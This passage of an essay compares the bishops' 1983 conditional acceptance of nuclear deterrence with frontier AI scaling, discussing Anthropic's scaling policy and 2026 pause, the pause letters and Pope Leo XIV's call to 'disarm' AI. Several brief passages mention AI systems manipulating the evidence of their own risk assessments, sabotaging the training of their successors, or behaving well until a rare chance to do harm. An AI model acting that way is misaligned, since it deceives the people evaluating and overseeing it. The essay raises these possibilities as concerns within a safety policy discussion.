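Amodei, meanwhile, had urged the whole industry in an essay on 12 September to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's filing in October suggested that the company would not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing to mean that the business depended on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

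On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause went further than the policy required, which is evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial cost it has not promised to bear.

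This pause still differs from the one promised in 2023, which covered training. The acceleration threshold concerns what models do inside the company, where a new model can speed up research as soon as staff begin to use it, even if it is kept from customers. The pause was also voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time. The July text was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

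### Those who would stop

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the best-known call for a halt, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023, two weeks after *Core Views*. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, but no major laboratory paused.

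The letter's signers wanted developers to build more powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be good and its risks manageable. The signers did not oppose building it in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter's demands were too weak.

In October 2025 the same institute published a statement of about thirty words calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio was again among the signers.

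The proposed prohibition also sets a condition, but it would not allow development to start until scientists agreed that it was safe. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed development to continue until someone found a danger that the company couldn't handle. When the evidence is unclear, as METR's was, work can therefore continue under a scaling policy but not under the prohibition.

In November 2026 the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

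Bengio had already urged safety-minded staff to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October). This contradicts the last step of Anthropic's argument, that careful people do more good at the frontier than outside it. Whether he is right depends partly on who would replace them. If a safety researcher leaves and the company continues at the same speed, its models may become more dangerous. If enough of them leave, the company may find it harder to recruit, or to persuade governments that it is more careful than its competitors.

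The strongest practical objection to a halt is that a government or company could cheat. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro made this point in June 2026 in *When AI Builds Itself*, though they also argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause. According to 龙's Chinese report, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, they warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept going while others stopped might take the lead. This is a good reason to work on ways of checking compliance. It is a weaker argument against a pause among a few companies with large, well-known data centres, although someone would still have to inspect what the computers were doing.

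### Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI

On 25 May 2026, presenting his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV said that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed", a stronger word than any of these groups had used. He added that he had chosen the word deliberately, and he linked it to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, which he said reflected an awareness that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control.

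Arms Control Today's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes the pope's explanation that to disarm AI, people must free it from ways of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He did not mean that governments should dismantle it as they would a missile. He said AI should serve everyone, as nuclear energy should. He also said that disarming it was not enough and that people had to build a future for the whole human family.

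The encyclical contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel reached for the sky out of pride, while the people of Jerusalem rebuilt their city together. Leo accepts that a shared project may take longer. He values AI's uses in medicine and science, but objects to leaving the main decisions to a small technical elite, because a technology takes on the character of those who "devise, finance, regulate and use it".

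So his demand is mainly about who controls AI and for what purpose. It would apply as much to a modest system that selects targets or denies people work as to the most powerful model. A company could meet every one of its safety thresholds and still not satisfy the demand if it alone had chosen them.

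## How far nuclear deterrence and AI scaling are alike

Leo XIV connected AI with nuclear weapons, but he did not ask whether the American bishops' 1983 conditions for accepting deterrence would suit AI. Maryann Cusimano Love, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, discusses both subjects in Arms Control Today. She treats the bishops' letter as lower-level teaching that is "now outdated" and does not apply its tests to AI companies. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so one has to start from the letter and the companies' own policies.

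The US bishops have not judged AI scaling. They set up an AI task force in September 2026, and in November they released a recorded conversation among four bishops. Catholic Standard's *'A tool in human hands'* reports that the four discussed lost jobs, privacy and young people's reliance on chatbots, and that Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago mentioned developers who fear losing control of the technology. The article includes no verdict on whether companies should keep building more capable models.

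| | Deterrence in 1983 | AI scaling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts it | Bishops, who owned no weapons | Mainly the companies that build the models |
| What they accept | Keeping an arsenal while governments negotiate cuts | Building a series of ever more capable models |
| What good they expect meanwhile | No nuclear war, and independence for threatened nations | Safety research, influence on rivals and governments, useful products |
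| Recognising the goal | Inspectors can count warheads | No agreed measure of safety |
| Who checks | The public, without access to the war plan | Company staff, and outsiders whom the company admits |
| What failure triggers | Nothing stated | At Anthropic, delay in two unlikely situations |
| Risk of stopping alone | Coercion by a nuclear-armed rival | Lost business and influence, and perhaps a more careless leader |

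### Who accepts and who checks

The bishops had no financial stake in the missiles, while an AI company judges its own product. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They must also explain why they think the benefits justify the risks. Love sees a conflict of interest in such arrangements and thinks the Church can speak more frankly because it isn't selling AI.

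But because the bishops were independent, they had to take the government's word about its targets. AI companies' employees know far more about their models than any bishop knew about the war plan. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) quotes Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, who was discussing calls for a slowdown and thinks the judgment of the people closest to the technology deserves great respect. By September close to 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Insiders who ask for limits on their own industry are arguing against their financial interest, which makes them more believable than insiders who say it is safe to carry on.

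Outside evaluators have also seen more of AI development than the bishops saw of nuclear planning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's rules bar outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The company must obtain a full outside review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Each year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

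A government can hide warheads from weapons inspectors, but evaluators of AI face a further difficulty because the technology itself might interfere with the assessment. Anthropic warns that AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

### Whether anyone could recognise success

A government that destroys warheads would have to build new ones to reverse the reduction. But evidence that an AI model is safe may not apply to a more capable successor, so companies have to assess safety again for each new model. They could therefore make every model acceptably safe for its abilities and still never reach a point where further scaling was safe.

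Anthropic no longer promises a fixed set of tests. It recommends that each developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, and it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, a company can say it has reached the goal and a critic can disagree, with no agreed measurement to settle the dispute. The bishops were also vague about how to measure progress, though they could have chosen a measure.

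### Risk without a wrongful threat

In one respect, conditional acceptance is easier to defend for AI scaling than for nuclear deterrence. Grisez's main argument against deterrence was that it includes an intention to kill innocent people, which no hope of disarmament can excuse. An AI developer may expose people to grave danger, but it does not threaten to cause a catastrophe and would gain nothing from making such a threat believable. The moral question is therefore mostly about risk, which people can reasonably accept for a limited time.

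The National Conference of Catholic Bishops also argued from risk, and this argument is harder for AI companies to answer. In paragraph 161, the bishops wrote that any use of nuclear weapons would put the world in a situation "where we have no experience of control". Because there was also much testimony that control was impossible, they found no moral justification for subjecting humanity to the risk. Opponents of building AI far beyond human ability make nearly the same argument.

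The best reply is that AI developers can gain experience gradually by studying how to control weak models before they build strong ones, whereas generals cannot practice on a small nuclear war. But this only works while weaker models resemble stronger ones in the ways that matter for control, and Anthropic's original reason for building frontier models was that some of the worst problems might not appear in weaker ones. A company that relies heavily on that reason has weaker grounds for expecting to learn safely in small steps.

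### Sufficiency

The bishops did not specify a number of weapons in their test of sufficiency. They could still expect a level at which governments could stop building, because a country whose missiles would survive an attack can deter a rival with many more.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this in a formula. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the nuclear case, a government would strike first only if it valued winning at more than

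V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be fired, D is the damage if it does not, and I is the loss from acting itself. If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 50 percent, V* is 102. If π is 10 percent, V* rises to 910, and if D is also ten times as large, V* rises to 9,010. Well-protected missiles and the destructiveness of nuclear war therefore both discourage an attack, and a country with such missiles can wait in relative safety.

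In the AI race, a larger D, meaning a worse catastrophe, gives a company no extra reason to wait, because it will suffer the catastrophe anyway if a rival causes it. A company that waits also has nothing like a second-strike force to protect it.

This result assumes that one company's waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. But if the chance is 10 percent when the company races and 9 percent when it waits, because its rivals then feel less pressure to hurry, the size of the catastrophe matters again. If D is 1,000, for example, waiting reduces the expected loss by 10. Much of the disagreement between careful developers and their critics is about how much one company's waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

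AI scaling lacks the threat of retaliation that nuclear deterrence relies on, and some strategists want to add one. Under a scheme called MAIM, governments would deter one another from pushing AI too far by threatening to sabotage projects that do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that this requires every important government to believe the threat, and that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". It argues that the scheme would raise the risk of military escalation, though an open race would too. Enforcing a limit on AI this way would bring back some of the dangers that made the bishops want to move beyond deterrence.

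Companies could also define sufficiency by what they need AI for. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need models near the frontier, but the frontier moves whenever anyone releases a better model. If several companies each insist on staying near it, they all keep building. Paul VI described the same pattern among governments that each wanted a small margin of superiority.

A fixed limit on AI capability is possible in principle. The 2023 pause letter proposed GPT-4 as a temporary limit, and the proposed ban on superintelligence would set a much higher one. The leading companies have agreed to neither. A developer could set itself a more modest limit by listing the next safety experiments that its existing models can't support, then building only the least capable model that can. But a new model may have new faults that add experiments to the list, and the company would still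 have a commercial reason to build a better model once its researchers had what they needed.

### Weapons kept idle and models put to work

In paragraph 136 the bishops call it strange that governments prepare for nuclear war on a vast scale when their "declared purpose is not to use the weapons". That purpose allowed the bishops to accept possession while condemning most uses. Possession and use are harder to separate for AI, because a model has to be used to do any good.

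The nearest equivalent to possession without use is a model that a company has trained but not released. The company's staff still use it, and if they use it to speed up AI research, they contribute to one of the dangers that most worry Anthropic. Anthropic also thinks that sabotage by AI systems is, for now, most likely to be a problem inside AI companies, where models could influence the training and testing of their successors. Withholding a model from release protects the public from misuse but does little about either danger.

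On the other hand, developers see models in use fail in small ways every day and can correct many of the faults. Nuclear strategists had only false alarms and crises to learn from, and a complete failure of deterrence might have left no chance to learn from it. A reviewer of AI scaling therefore has much more evidence than the bishops had in 1988 or 1993. That evidence could mislead, however, if a model behaved well in ordinary work and badly only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious harm.

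Customers also come to depend on the AI models they use and will object if one is withdrawn, whereas few people would object to losing a warhead. But a company could stop scaling without withdrawing anything, by no longer training more capable models while still selling the ones it has. This corresponds to the "halt" on new nuclear weapons that the bishops put back into their text in Chicago, not to disarmament. The people who would lose most are those whom a future model might have helped, for instance by speeding up the search for a medicine.

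### Stopping alone

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had more than 1,200 signatures when it appeared in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the means to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

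Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone stopped. The superpowers were in much the same position over new weapons, but a country that disarmed alone in 1983 might have lost its independence, whereas a company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and its place in the race. The public is worse off only if the companies that overtake it are more dangerous. Executives can easily mistake a loss to their company for a loss to the public, and they have a strong incentive to do so.

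An agreement would remove most of the difficulty. In September, an appeal published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. Christian reports that President Trump told the United Nations the same month that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". The bishops had wanted the superpowers to make agreements of this kind, and they met a similar obstacle in Washington.

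The bishops proposed independent initiatives, limited steps that one side would take first and that would lapse if the other side didn't respond. This was a middle course between waiting for an agreement and stopping alone. Anthropic did something similar on 30 November.

### A test for training runs

The third test of paragraph 188 requires a government to assess each new weapon by whether it makes steps toward disarmament more or less likely. For AI, a reviewer might ask:

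*Will this training run make it more or less likely that developers can show that catastrophic risk is contained before they build models that could cause a catastrophe?*

The reviewer has to compare the run with a specific alternative, such as the same run six months later. Comparing it with a world without AI would not help anyone decide what to do. The comparison then depends on four estimates.

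| What the reviewer must estimate | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How much safety research the new model makes possible | A list, written before training, of experiments that existing models cannot support |
| How much sooner the next model arrives | Measurements of how far AI is speeding up the company's research |
| Whether protections will be ready | Dates and outside tests for security, monitoring and safeguards, with training dependent on the results |
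| How competitors will respond | Their announced plans, and whether they have slowed down after earlier delays |

Anthropic's November decision shows how this might work. Besides pausing general releases, the company delayed training its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That brings the decision closer to the company's abandoned 2023 promise than a pause in releases alone would have. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the first and largest stage of training will now begin in January 2027. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period for research that expands AI capabilities, and it wants a legal restriction of 60 to 90 days on AI self-improvement.

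The delay probably passes the test. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, a month's delay puts off what used to be two months' progress and gives its staff a month to finish protections. The main risk is that a more careless competitor might pull ahead, but that is unlikely to matter much in a month. The delay would do considerably more good if other companies reciprocated, as Khrushchev did when Kennedy halted nuclear testing.

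To judge whether the January run passes, a reviewer would need to know which protections Anthropic means to finish first and whether it will postpone the run again if they are late. If training starts in January whatever happens, the company has changed its timetable without accepting a condition. A reviewer should also ask what the staff examined during the 14-day wait and how often they stopped or changed a project as a result.

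A company can defend almost any AI model as a tool for safety research, much as an administration in 1983 could defend almost any missile as a bargaining chip. The bishops dealt with this problem better in 1988, when they put the burden of proof on supporters of missile defence. An AI company could accept the same burden by recording its four estimates before training and letting outsiders compare them with the results. If the promised experiments never took place, nobody should accept the same justification for the next model. Better protections may also lead a company to train something more dangerous than it would have risked without them, so they are not enough by themselves.

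### What conditional acceptance can achieve

When people accept a dangerous practice on stated conditions, others can judge the practice by those conditions. The bishops used tests they had already published to oppose the MX and the early deployment of missile defences, and in 2005 Migliore could say that governments had broken the terms on which the Church had tolerated their weapons. How the bishops wrote the letter also mattered. America magazine finds it prophetic partly because they worked through several drafts and consulted a wide range of experts. A short condemnation would have needed much less study and given officials less reason to answer it.

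As with nuclear deterrence, published conditions have let outsiders hold AI developers to account. Because Anthropic had published a threshold and promised to pause, METR could report that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold, and critics could accuse it of breaking its promise. Neither is possible when a developer makes no such commitments.

This argument assumes that AI scaling would continue without anyone's approval. If so, the alternative to scaling with conditions is scaling without them, and a critic who refuses to discuss conditions loses some influence and gains nothing. The argument also assumes that the people who set the conditions are willing to withdraw their acceptance, which the bishops never gave officials much reason to expect.

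### How acceptance can outlast its conditions

The opposing lesson is that people remember the acceptance and forget the conditions. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Taking the Bishops Seriously* that the bishops' conclusion did not follow from their premises, and that even a consistent version of it would not have sanctioned American policy as it stood. She was right to distinguish the deterrent the bishops described from the one that existed. But the deterrent they described did not exist, so missile crews could serve only in the existing one, and the existing policy benefited from the bishops' approval. The Reagan administration had claimed their support while they were still revising their drafts.

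Meanwhile, deterrence became harder to end. America magazine says the nuclear powers "institutionalized" it instead of moving toward disarmament, with the United States spending more than $30 billion a year maintaining and modernising its weapons. Each year that deterrence was accepted, more people had careers, contracts and plans that depended on it. AI companies can acquire investors, customers and data centres much faster.

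Anthropic's promise to pause shows how much people can trust a condition before it is tested. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic replaced it nine months later. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast, as Ulysses did so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way. But Anthropic's board could vote to release the company from its commitment, whereas Ulysses had told his crew to tie him tighter if he begged to be released.

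People who had joined or defended the company because of that promise could not take back their help, and the models they had helped to build still existed. The right to withdraw acceptance later may therefore be less useful for AI than it was for deterrence. Governments can dismantle a missile they should not have built, but they would find it much harder to eliminate developers' knowledge of how to train a more capable model.

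Those who draw this lesson must assume that refusal would achieve something, and the nuclear record offers little evidence that it would. The United Methodist bishops refused to bless deterrence in 1986, and nobody has shown that this removed more warheads than the Catholic bishops' conditions did. AI companies may be more vulnerable to refusal than the Pentagon was, because they depend on fairly few researchers, who can easily find other work, and on investors who can put their money elsewhere. But if refusal weakened only the most careful company, its rivals would carry on with less competition. Refusal would reduce the danger only if it also slowed those rivals or persuaded governments to slow everyone.
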